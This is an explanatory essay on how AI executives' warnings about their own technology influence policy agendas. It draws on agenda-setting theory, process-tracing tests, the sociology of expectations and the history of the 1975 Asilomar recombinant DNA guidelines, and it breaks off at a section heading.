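# How Risk Narratives from Industry Insiders Shape AI Policy Agendas

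## What it means for an insider to shape a policy agenda

Executives of artificial intelligence companies often use books, essays and testimony to legislatures to warn governments that the technology they build is dangerous and to propose ways of controlling it. Whether these warnings change what governments do is a question about policy agendas, which political scientists have debated since the 1960s.

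In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models, as Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* reported. Senators of both parties supported a new federal agency for AI at the same hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

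An executive may change what officials discuss without changing what they think the problem is, and may change their view of the problem without changing the law. In 2023, senators took up Altman's idea for an agency the day he proposed it, but no such agency exists. Neither fact alone seems enough to judge his influence.

Some terms first. An insider is a person who leads or works at a company that builds the technology in question, as distinct from an academic, a campaigner or an official. (The boundary leaks a little. Someone who resigned last month still knows what the company knew then, and may still own its shares.)

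A risk narrative is an account that links a danger, its cause, a forecast of when it will arrive and a remedy, and that presents someone as able to apply the remedy. An example is "Within three years AI will help amateurs build weapons, because companies release it untested, so a federal agency should test it first." TheCLAIM "AI could be catastrophic" is not a risk narrative, because it only names a danger. The cause a speaker picks affects the remedy they favor. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, following the policy scholar Deborah Stone, contrasts accidents such as floods, which are nobody's fault, with harms that somebody knowingly caused, such as pollution from a company that put profit first. An executive who blames AI danger on a race that no single firm can leave will want different laws from a critic who blames the firm for racing.

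The policy agenda is the set of problems and remedies that officials are seriously considering at a given time, whether or not they go on to enact anything. Much of the field still uses the framework from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which separates the governmental agenda, the subjects that officials take seriously, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects up for a decision. The book draws on 23 case studies and 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government between 1976 and 1979, according to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary.

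### How a subject gets onto the agenda

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes Kingdon's three "streams", which run through government at the same time and largely independently. Kingdon proposed them in place of the intuitive sequence in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and pick one. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A subject reaches the agenda when the streams meet during a short "policy window", usually with help from "policy entrepreneurs", who invest effort in joining a problem to a solution they favour.

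Many policy windows open, but most close unused because attention shifts to another problem (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). There is rarely time to design a remedy from scratch, so it helps to have one ready. This gives an advantage to insiders who present a problem and a policy together, such as an executive who warns of a danger and proposes a licensing scheme, whether or not they are right.

It also makes insiders easy to overrate. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, give the main hypothesis of Kingdon's successors: agenda change becomes likelier if a window opens, the streams are ready for joining and an entrepreneur promotes the change. The entrepreneur is only one of those conditions. An executive who speaks the week after a scandal may look very persuasive when the scandal did most of the work, and the same speech a year earlier might have sunk without trace. (Scandals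 and disasters are not sufficient either. Thomas Birkland found that their effect depends partly on whether organised groups stand ready to use them, as Signé notes.)

Later scholars have distinguished different parts of the entrepreneur's job. Åsa Knaggård's "problem brokers" frame a condition as a public problem and press policymakers to accept that framing, without necessarily offering a solution. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé reviews, call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they do this and also promote their own platforms as solutions, lobby, and fund research. Kingdon also distinguished visible participants, who mostly affect which subjects come up, from hidden specialists, who mostly affect which alternatives officials consider. A chief executive at a hearing is highly visible, but the company's less visible engineers and lawyers, who answer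 the committee staff's questions afterwards, may have more influence on what the staff write down.

Once a subject is on the agenda, people can still disagree about what the problem is. Problem definition is the choice of what a policy problem consists of. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) treats a definition as including causes, consequences and a theory of how to improve matters. Its example is government paperwork, which federal agencies use to collect information and which the people filling in the forms resent. From the 1930s to 1974, the prevailing view in Washington was that agencies knew what they needed to ask, and that the burden became unreasonable only when two agencies asked for the same thing. The Federal Reports Act of 1942 therefore gave the Bureau of the Budget the job of reviewing requests and stopping duplicates. After 1974, President Ford and allies in Congress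 argued that bureaucrats ask for too much because other people bear the burden. This diagnosis led to a cap on the burden each agency could impose, regular reviews of every form and, in 1980, a Paperwork Reduction Act that repealed the 1942 law.

The government needed information and citizens hated filling out forms both before and after the problem was redefined. But citizens who complained had been seen as failing to appreciate the government's needs, whereas the new definition meant that agencies had to justify themselves. Weiss argues that whoever gets a definition accepted also influences which evidence officials look at and whom they invite to take part.

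A new technology leaves more room for this sort of contest than paperwork did. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislative offices in the US and followed four debates over AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They found that AI had no clear definition as a problem and no institution obviously responsible for it, so advocates could attach it to whichever policy field made the politics easiest. This matters to insiders because the definition of the problem affects who counts as an expert. Civil rights lawyers are experts on discrimination in hiring, but if the problem is a future system that its operators cannot control, many of the experts work for the companies building such systems.

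Shaping an agenda also includes keeping issues off it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized students of power for looking only at decisions. They used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. By that reasoning, a hearing on future catastrophe could be safe if it keeps the committee away from something the companies would like even less.

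It is hard to show that someone kept a subject off an agenda. Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept of a nondecision conflates covert control by particular people with a general bias in the system that nobody operates. A subject can also be crowded out when another problem draws attention away from it, without anyone intending this. So the fact that a committee did not discuss a subject proves very little by itself. Better evidence would be a record showing that someone tried to raise the subject, who stopped them, and how.

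### Four levels of influence

An insider can have influence at any of four levels:

- attention: officials spend time on the subject
- problem definition: officials accept the insider's account of what the danger is and where it comes from
- choice of remedy: officials prefer the insider's kind of solution to the alternatives
- enacted text: the remedy survives into a law or another binding rule

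Suppose the head of a delivery-drone company warns that one faulty software update could bring down every drone over a city, and asks for a national office to license updates. A parliamentary committee that has never discussed drones then holds hearings. Its report describes the danger as a shared software fault, nearly in the executive's words, but recommends making drone companies pay for any damage their drones cause and leaves out licensing. The executive has influenced the committee's attention and its definition of the problem, but not its choice of remedy. If constituents had filled the hearings with complaints about cameras over their gardens, drones would still have been high on the agenda, but the executive would have failed to get the committee to define the problem as a software fault.

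Daniel Schiff compared public attention to AI on social media with attention to it in Congress. Signé reports that Schiff found policymakers followed the public's lead on AI's economic side but not on its ethics, even though their own interest in ethics was growing. People outside government could apparently draw policymakers' attention to AI but not choose which aspect of it received that attention.

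The gap between a favoured remedy and an enacted text is wider still. Kingdon's framework originally ended with agenda-setting, and scholars have since added a second round of joining, in which ministers or legislators seek a majority. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg write that they do this through concessions, package deals and manipulation. The person who first raised the alarm may have no part in that bargaining, and the result may be ambiguous enough for several people to claim as their own.

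The levels do not always come in order. A company lawyer can influence the text of a bill with almost no attention, by getting in a clause on a subject that the public and most legislators have never thought about. Success at the last level does not guarantee results either. When Ford ordered agencies to cut their number of forms by a tenth, Weiss reports that they often complied by stapling several short forms together into a longer one.

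### Four tests of influence

The claim that an insider had influence at one of these levels is a causal claim about a single case, and nobody can observe, for example, how 2023 would have gone without Altman's involvement. Researchers usually test such claims by process tracing, which means checking for the evidence that each step implied by the claim should have left.

Evidence varies in strength. Mahoney, in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes "hoop" tests, which a hypothesis must pass to remain viable, from "smoking gun" tests, which strongly support a hypothesis that passes but do not rule out one that fails. When there is real doubt about how to interpret the evidence, either kind becomes a weaker "straw in the wind" test, which can favor or count against a hypothesis but cannot settle the question. Evidence that both confirms one explanation and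 rules out the others is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a guidance website for evaluators.

The simplest test is whether the warning came first. If officials were already describing the problem the same way, the insider did not introduce that description, though he or she may have given it weight. Timing is therefore a hoop test: failing it rules out a claim, but passing it shows little, since plenty of things come before a law without causing it. It is also hard to establish who was first. Kingdon found that tracing an idea to its origin leads to an infinite regress, because every source has an earlier source. The licensing agency is a small example, since an OpenAI research scientist had proposed a regulatory agency the month before Altman testified, as Vice noted.

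The match test checks whether official texts use the warning's distinctive terms. Common words such as "risk" or "safety" in a bill are not evidence of any particular person's influence. An odd phrase, an unusual numerical threshold or a copied mistake is much better evidence, and might be close to conclusive. Even then, the executive and the legislative aide may both have read the same academic paper, or the executive may have borrowed from the government. A match also does not show whether anyone in government acted differently because of the warning.

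A subtler problem with matching is that people often ask only for what they expect to get, which Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, call the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills that most members already like will see them all pass without having shown any power over Congress. Likewise, if an executive asks only for what legislators are ready to give, the requests will closely match the resulting policy, but the match won't show that the executive influenced it.

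Meetings, testimony, visitor logs and advisory body membership are evidence of access. If no connection can be found between the speaker and the people who made the decision, influence is hard to believe. But the connection may be indirect, since officials can read an insider's book without ever meeting the author. A meeting also does not prove persuasion, because officials may have invited the executive after they had already settled on the subject and wanted a famous witness.

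Researchers can also ask participants who influenced them. Dür (2008), reviewing research on lobbying in the European Union, lists this "attributed influence" as one of three approaches, alongside process tracing and "preference attainment", which compares the outcome with what each group wanted. Participants' accounts are useful, particularly as evidence of access, but participants have reasons to exaggerate their own part or play down someone else's.

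The remaining test is the counterfactual one, whether the same thing would have happened anyway. It matters most and is the least likely to be settled with certainty. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed any sentry's order, so the threat isn't why he stopped. The senators of May 2023 may have been in a similar position. Axios (2023) reported that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to do so on AI. That regret gave him a reason to hold hearings regardless of who ran OpenAI or what they said.

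Research on lobbying typically covers only the issues on which groups actively lobbied, so it can miss organisations that get what they want while hardly lobbying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic to examine how far this happens. To the extent that it does, a company's satisfaction with a law is poor evidence that its executives' warnings produced it.

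An investigator can check whether governments that heard the warning acted differently from those that did not. This comparison is never clean, because legislators in different countries read the same news, and a government that never met the executive has probably still heard the warning. An investigator can also check whether officials ignored other warnings from the same person and, if so, how those warnings differed. It also helps to write down in advance what one would expect to find if a rival explanation, such as an election or a scandal, were true. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg warn that case studies in this field easily fall into storytelling and confirmation bias, and a case in which a vivid speech is followed by a busy legislature is prone to both.

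## How claims about a technology's future act on the present

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future change what people fund, build and regulate now. To trace an executive's influence, a researcher has to explain the steps between a speech and a law, and sociologists of science have worked out steps of this kind for promises about new technologies. They have written much less about warnings, so applying their work to executives who call their own products dangerous takes some care.

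Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. For a forecast that surgeons will transplant pig hearts within ten years, this means asking who makes the forecast, who believes it and what the believers do next. Sociologists can answer these questions whether or not the forecast comes true.

A claim is performative if it helps to bring about what it describes. Nerlich (2017) explains that portraying the future in a certain way prompts actions, such as investments, that move the present towards that future. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), is a standard statement of the idea. According to Barkett's (2026) summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that somebody will fulfil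 the promise. But Brown and Michael stress that "the past is littered with failed futures", often because the materials did not work as hoped or the public was unimpressed.

### From promise to requirement

In the thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente traced this process in a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the growth of a field around membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. The resulting model is the promise-requirement cycle.

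Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, is a good example. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, lists it among the fields that went through such cycles, and Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, a regulator and others who had lived through it. In outline:

1. Someone makes a promise. In the early 1990s, new methods let scientists give animal tissue some genetic features of the human immune system. Enthusiasts said that animal organs for transplant were just around the corner.
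2. Other people put the promise on their own agendas. A researcher recalled that a large drug company put in a lot of money, partly because transplant patients would need its kind of medicine. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard as well.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. The vague picture turned into a specific task, which was to get past hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Something that researchers could try had become something that others expected them to deliver.
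4. The requirement buys time. Backers who have accepted the promise have a reason to keep paying before there is any treatment to show.
5. The backers judge the results. These can fall well short of the promise, Audétat notes, provided they are convincing enough for another round of funding. In this case researchers found other immune barriers behind the one they had been working on, and by the early 2000s many had left the field.

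Promises about a technology bind people partly because promisers appeal to the general idea of progress, which few people like to oppose. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of TS promises*, write that promises help to create a horizon of expectation in which the new technology appears necessary. Someone who declines to fund it then seems to be refusing the future, not just one project.

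In these interviews, a regulator remarked that the official committee on xenotransplantation included a transplant surgeon because people expected whole organs to be transplanted. It had no neurologists, although transplanting animal cells into the brain was another possible use. This matters for policy because the expectation had determined who counted as an expert, much as the definition of a problem does.

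The interviews are weaker evidence of what influenced the funding. Brown and Michael point out that people tend to revise their memory of old expectations to fit what happened, and these interviewees were looking back about ten years. The committee's membership is more certain, since anyone could check it against a list.

Audétat also notes exceptions to the cycle. Some technologies deliver results but lose their funding because investors find them unattractive or they bother vested interests. Others fail to deliver and keep receiving money. Audétat attributes this to popularity, since backers find a promise more compelling the more popular it is. Popularity can consist of enthusiasm or concern, so warnings may contribute to it.

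### Who doubts a technology

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work. Brown and Michael use this pattern, called the certainty trough, to interpret their interviews. People who do the experiments are rather uncertain, because they see how much can go wrong in a laboratory. People who use the results without producing them are more certain. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders and competitors, who may object on moral, economic or political grounds.

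Brown and Michael had a small test of this in stem cells, the exciting new field at the time of their interviews. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, where much of the interest in cloning began, thought stem cells would run into the same "brick walls" as animal organs. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation, but would mainly be a user of stem cells, expected fewer obstacles because putting a pig kidney into a person is unnatural. The likely user was more optimistic than the researcher, which fits the pattern, but a handful of interviews cannot establish it.

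Brown and Michael add a proviso that matters a good deal for company executives. Scientists who are raising money make confident claims about work that they doubt at the bench. Brown and Michael treat this as one person playing two roles, researcher and entrepreneur, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. They also note who bears the cost. Entrepreneurs can profit early from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public policymakers usually carry the burden if the technology fails later. (The proviso comes at a price. If the same person can be at the rim of the trough on Monday and at the bottom on Tuesday, it becomes hard to find anyone who contradicts the model.)

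An AI executive's warning does not fit neatly on this curve. MacKenzie's curve mostly describes doubt about whether a technology works. An executive who says that a system will soon be too powerful to control is worried about the consequences but sounds quite sure of the capability. An alarming speech can therefore come from the bottom of the trough, where doubt is lowest, and officials who hear it as modesty may have misread it.

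### Shared visions and the people who start them

Expectations are fairly specific claims, such as "trials will begin in 1996", while a sociotechnical imaginary is broader. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who developed the concept by comparing countries, define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that advances in science and technology would make attainable. The belief that medicine will one day have a spare part for every failing organ might qualify if hospitals, funding agencies and the public all shared it and acted on it. Such a belief can survive many missed dates, even though each one ends an expectation.

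Barkett identifies three features of imaginaries. They include a view about how people ought to live, they depend on repeated public performance by institutions, and once established they make one possible future look like the only one. The word "desirable" in the definition is somewhat too narrow, since people also share pictures of futures they dread. Audétat cites the definition but notes that the future need not be desirable.

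Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a picture of a technology's future that a small group close to the technology announces before a wider public has accepted it. Barkett, who applies the concept to essays by AI executives, emphasises the authority that speakers gain from this closeness to the technology. Listeners treat a prediction from the head of a company as informed testimony about what is coming, but not the same prediction from an anonymous blogger. The group's authority also tends to spread from technical questions to social ones, on which its members may know no more than anyone else.

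Barkett also argues that a stable imaginary shuts out alternatives, which "simply do not appear". This claim is close to Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecisions and is just as hard to prove.

### Why the hype cycle is a poor guide

Many people meet these ideas through the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, expectations for a new technology rise quickly to a peak, collapse into disillusionment and then settle at a realistic level. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine note in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients decide on investments. An official who believed in the curve could reasonably expect alarm about a technology to pass by itself, and so decide to wait.

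Researchers have several reasons to doubt the model. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, collects criticisms that it is a folk theory, inaccurate, and too simple to capture what drives innovation. Technologies also differ in how they recover from disappointment, since those with broad or vague uses can be rebranded or redirected more easily than narrowly defined products.

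A deeper problem is that the reasoning is circular. People call a technology young because expectations for it are high, and then explain the high expectations by its youth. Brown and Michael found this circularity in the similar story their interviewees told, in which optimism gives way to obstruction. Without a separate measure of how far the technology has developed, nobody can say where on the curve it is. Xenotransplantation seemed finished to many of those interviewees, and one wondered whether there would ever be a "phase two". But in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically edited pig kidney into a living patient.

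The history of AI also fits the curve badly. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) studied the field's history since 1955, interviewed 25 specialists based in the UK, and concluded that hype moves from one social group to another instead of fading. AI is a bundle of applications, and people kept developing many of them through the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, the two periods usually described as "AI winters", when investors lost faith.

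Gartner, too, influences the market it describes. Audétat describes Gartner's curve as a tool that helps to organise the market in promises. If managers buy a technology because the curve shows it beginning to climb, the curve has helped to cause that climb.

### Whether a warning can work as a promise does

Warnings about a technology often appear alongside promises. According to Selin (2006), discussion of nanotechnology was full of both from the beginning. It is harder to tell whether a warning can attract money, allies or authority, as a promise can.

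The closest study, Tutton's *Promising pessimism* (2011), examined filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by three biotechnology firms, deCODE Genetics, DNAPrint Genomics and NitroMed. Alongside their hopeful projections, the firms described futures they wanted to avoid, including failures, disappointments and financial losses. Gardner, Samuel and Williams explain why in *Sociology of Low Expectations* (2015). The Commission lets firms publish optimistic statements on condition that they also identify what might prevent the good outcome, and doing so protects them from the accusation that they misled investors. In Tutton's phrase, companies have to "tack back and forth between pessimistic and optimistic forecasts".

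This finding does not transfer easily to an executive's book about catastrophe. Risk factors are a standard item in a US company's annual report, as *Management disclosure of risk factors and COVID-19* describes, whereas an executive chooses to write a book. More importantly, Tutton's firms mainly warned that they might fail, while an insider's danger claim tends to be that the technology will succeed and do harm. A warning of failure makes a product look weaker, but a warning of danger can make it look stronger, so the two warnings could have opposite effects on an audience.

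Gardner and colleagues found another use for low expectations when they studied a British children's hospital team that treats severe movement disorders by stimulating the brain with implanted electrodes. Parents arrived hoping that their child would walk or talk, partly because of press reports about the best cases. The clinicians persuaded them to adopt modest, personal goals. Gardner and colleagues call this "recalibration" and argue that it helps the therapy spread, because a treatment with a modest goal is less likely to disappoint. Again, the pessimism was about benefits, and the evidence comes from one team.

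Gardner and colleagues also say that the pessimistic projections in company filings are not performative, since firms want to avoid those futures, not bring them about. That seems right about the bad outcome but too hasty about the other forecasts that accompany it. Suppose the head of a software firm says, "In five years our program will run a bank without staff, and unless licensed operators supervise it, it will empty the accounts." That sentence contains three forecasts. The claim about capability may attract investors who help to make it true. The claim about licensed operators may lead a legislature to create them. Only the claim about empty accounts is supposed to make itself false, by leading people who believe it to prevent it.

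A danger claim could therefore work in three steps. First, it makes the technology seem more powerful, because a program capable of serious harm would also be capable of useful work. Second, it creates a duty to act, as a promise does once people accept it, except that people who ignore a danger may be to blame for the harm rather than just missing a benefit. Third, it assigns that duty to someone. In the promise-requirement cycle, the duty to deliver falls mainly on those who made the promise. A warning can put the duty on the speaker's company, the government, rivals or all of them, depending on which cause the speaker picks. The speaker gains authority mostly where the remedy needs knowledge that only the speaker's company has.

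The duty can even be to build the technology. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a war ends after atomic bombs cause mass destruction. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and by Audétat's account it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that others must develop such a bomb before the Nazis did. The novel would hardly have had that effect without the Nazi threat.

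Audétat's main evidence that gloom attracts attention comes from forecasts about jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. The Huffington Post turned this into a headline that 47% of all jobs "will be automated by 2034", and the figure spread around the world. A more cautious 2014 report from the Pew Research Center had almost no impact in the media. Of about 200 reports on the future of work published between 2013 and 2018, two-thirds came out in the last two years of that period, which Audétat attributes directly to the excitement. He suggests that the futures promised by earlier campaigns had become too optimistic to be credible, so pessimistic ones attracted more attention and were more readily believed.

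The case shows that a frightening number can spread more widely than a reassuring one. It is weaker evidence about insiders, since Frey and Osborne were academics. It is even weaker evidence that the number caused the reports that followed, because AI improved quickly in those years and that would have prompted many of them anyway.

### A theory that may explain too much

By this point the theory can explain almost anything a speaker might say as self-serving. Optimism builds alliances, modesty preserves them, pessimism in a filing makes the optimism permissible, and talk of catastrophe advertises power. A determined critic could even read silence as concealment. If every possible statement serves the speaker, we learn nothing about a particular warning from the claim that it did so, and no evidence could refute that claim.

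On a rival explanation, executives' essays are ordinary signals to investors and regulators from people who know what they want. Barkett accepts this as far as it goes but argues that the essays also create the interests they seem to express, by establishing their authors as rightful stewards of the technology. That may be true, but it leaves no way to identify those interests apart from the essays, which we would need in order to test whether the essays served them.

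This objection differs from the complaint that the executives' own claims are hard to check. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about an undefined future are nearly impossible to verify in the present, and the same is true of warnings without dates. A speaker can solve that problem by giving a date and saying what should have happened by then, but the theory about speakers needs a different solution.

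Van Lente's model describes how promises become obligations, which can hurt the people who made the promises, as the xenotransplantation researchers discovered. It doesn't require every statement to benefit whoever makes it. It helps to claim only that insiders' warnings of danger tend to increase the perceived power of their technology and their own authority over it. This narrower claim could turn out to be false in several ways.

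An experiment could test this claim most directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning, a promise or a dry description of the same system. If those who read the warning rated the system as no more capable than the others did, and wanted its makers to have less say over it, the result would count against both parts of the claim. Close reading cannot settle the matter because, as Barkett concedes, it does not show whether audiences are persuaded.

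Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare companies whose leaders warn about AI's risks with similar companies whose leaders do not. The claim would be weaker if the companies that warn lost investors, staff and influence over policy but kept warning anyway. It would also be weaker if governments usually responded to insiders' warnings by giving control to someone else, for example through a moratorium or a public inspectorate that did not rely on the companies for expertise. Researchers would have to specify beforehand which benefit they expect and how soon, because almost anyone who speaks publicly eventually gains something from it.

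Private records can help show whether executives believed their public warnings about a technology. If they described the same dangers in internal memos, to colleagues they had no need to impress, it would be much less plausible that they wrote the warnings for effect. But even a sincere warning can make a technology seem more powerful, so evidence of sincerity would not show that the warning didn't do this.

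## What followed when biologists, nanotechnologists and genome scientists described the dangers

If warnings tend to increase the authority of the people who give them, the history of earlier technologies should show it. In three fields, people close to a new technology described its dangers long enough ago that historians can say what governments did next and whether the dangers arrived. Biologists warned about recombinant DNA in 1974. An engineer and a computer executive warned about nanotechnology between 1986 and 2000. From 1988, the head of the US effort to map the human genome set aside money for others to study what could go wrong with it.

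### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that joins pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. The combined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether the virus could cause cancer in people. Berg consulted other colleagues, some of whom were also uneasy, and postponed that part of the work. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during most of the dispute that followed.

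Berg's methods for joining DNA were cumbersome. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that made it easy, and a listener called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with a handful of colleagues for one day in April 1974.

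In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers feared that *E. coli* carrying such material might spread it among people, animals and plants, but said their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. The letter has every element of a risk narrative except a forecast of when harm would occur.

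Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Berg drew up the final invitation list.

Their answer was containment, which meant physical and biological barriers around the experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that the strength of the barriers should match the estimated risk, and described four grades of laboratory:

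- minimal risk: lab coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection
- low risk: no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols
- moderate risk: gloves, air pressure kept below that of the rooms outside, and host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory
- high risk: air locks, showers on the way out, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts

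The newer idea was to use weakened hosts. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on designing bacteria and viruses that would die if they escaped, and a group of virus specialists stayed up that night sketching one. A safer host could justify lighter physical containment. Someone copying random fragments of mammal DNA needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because such DNA might contain hidden viruses that infect people. Frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory and the safest host available. The organisers recommended postponing certain experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

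On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. One of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, described possible lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have final authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote through the night, and at noon the next day only four or five people voted against the resulting text. One of them, Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, objected to approving a text without seeing its wording.

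#### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda, according to Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha's *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), in Issues in Science and Technology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that weapons were omitted because many people thought a treaty had dealt with them. Countries including the US and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). The assumption that the treaty had settled the matter was reasonable at the time but badly wrong. It persisted in June 1982, when the NIH committee again declined to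 add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, on the ground that the convention already covered it.

Jasanoff and colleagues also criticise the conference for ignoring the deliberate release of modified crops, which activists and governments later fought over for decades. That criticism seems fair, but they go too far in claiming that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale was never discussed. The summary statement warns that serious problems may arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and it defers experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the product could be harmful. However, it doesn't propose how to deal with industry once companies took up the technology.

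The conference also neglected the question of who should decide, and this omission is unusually well documented. On the third day, the conference received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and asked for a longer pause while the public joined in. No formal discussion followed, and scientific talks filled the morning. The letter is better evidence than silence because it shows that somebody tried to raise the subject and failed. However, Fredrickson doesn't record anybody actively suppressing the letter, and a packed programme may have been enough to prevent discussion.

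#### What governments did

NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, as the letter had asked. The committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

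This is one of the clearest cases of influence at all four levels, from attention to binding text. The wording matches closely, the timing fits, and the biologists' access was so good that it weakens the comparison with ordinary lobbying. NIH paid for most of the conference, and Maxine Singer, an NIH scientist, helped organise it. NIH already relied on biologists to tell it which research to fund when it accepted their account of the problem.

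In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The NIH guidelines bound only people who took NIH money. Other federal agencies agreed to apply them, and most companies said they would comply voluntarily, but nobody could force the companies to do so.

Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* counts 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

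Many researchers had urged Congress that spring to pass uniform national rules, but they then fought the Senate bill. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of those who had first raised the alarm were now convinced that the work was completely safe, and were trying to prevent the strictest provisions. They also feared that towns and states would impose tighter limits. Harvard lobbied for federal rules that would override local ones, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a House chairman asking a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill.

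According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, two bills got through committee but none reached the floor of either house. The National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local proposal became law, but Johnson's brief, written for Congress at the time, reports that several states and towns did adopt rules. In June 1977, while the bills were in committee, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and led scientists to dismiss the fear that it could become an epidemic germ. It is therefore hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because legislators who lost interest that year could have been responding to the scientists' appeals or to their data.

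#### How the forecast turned out

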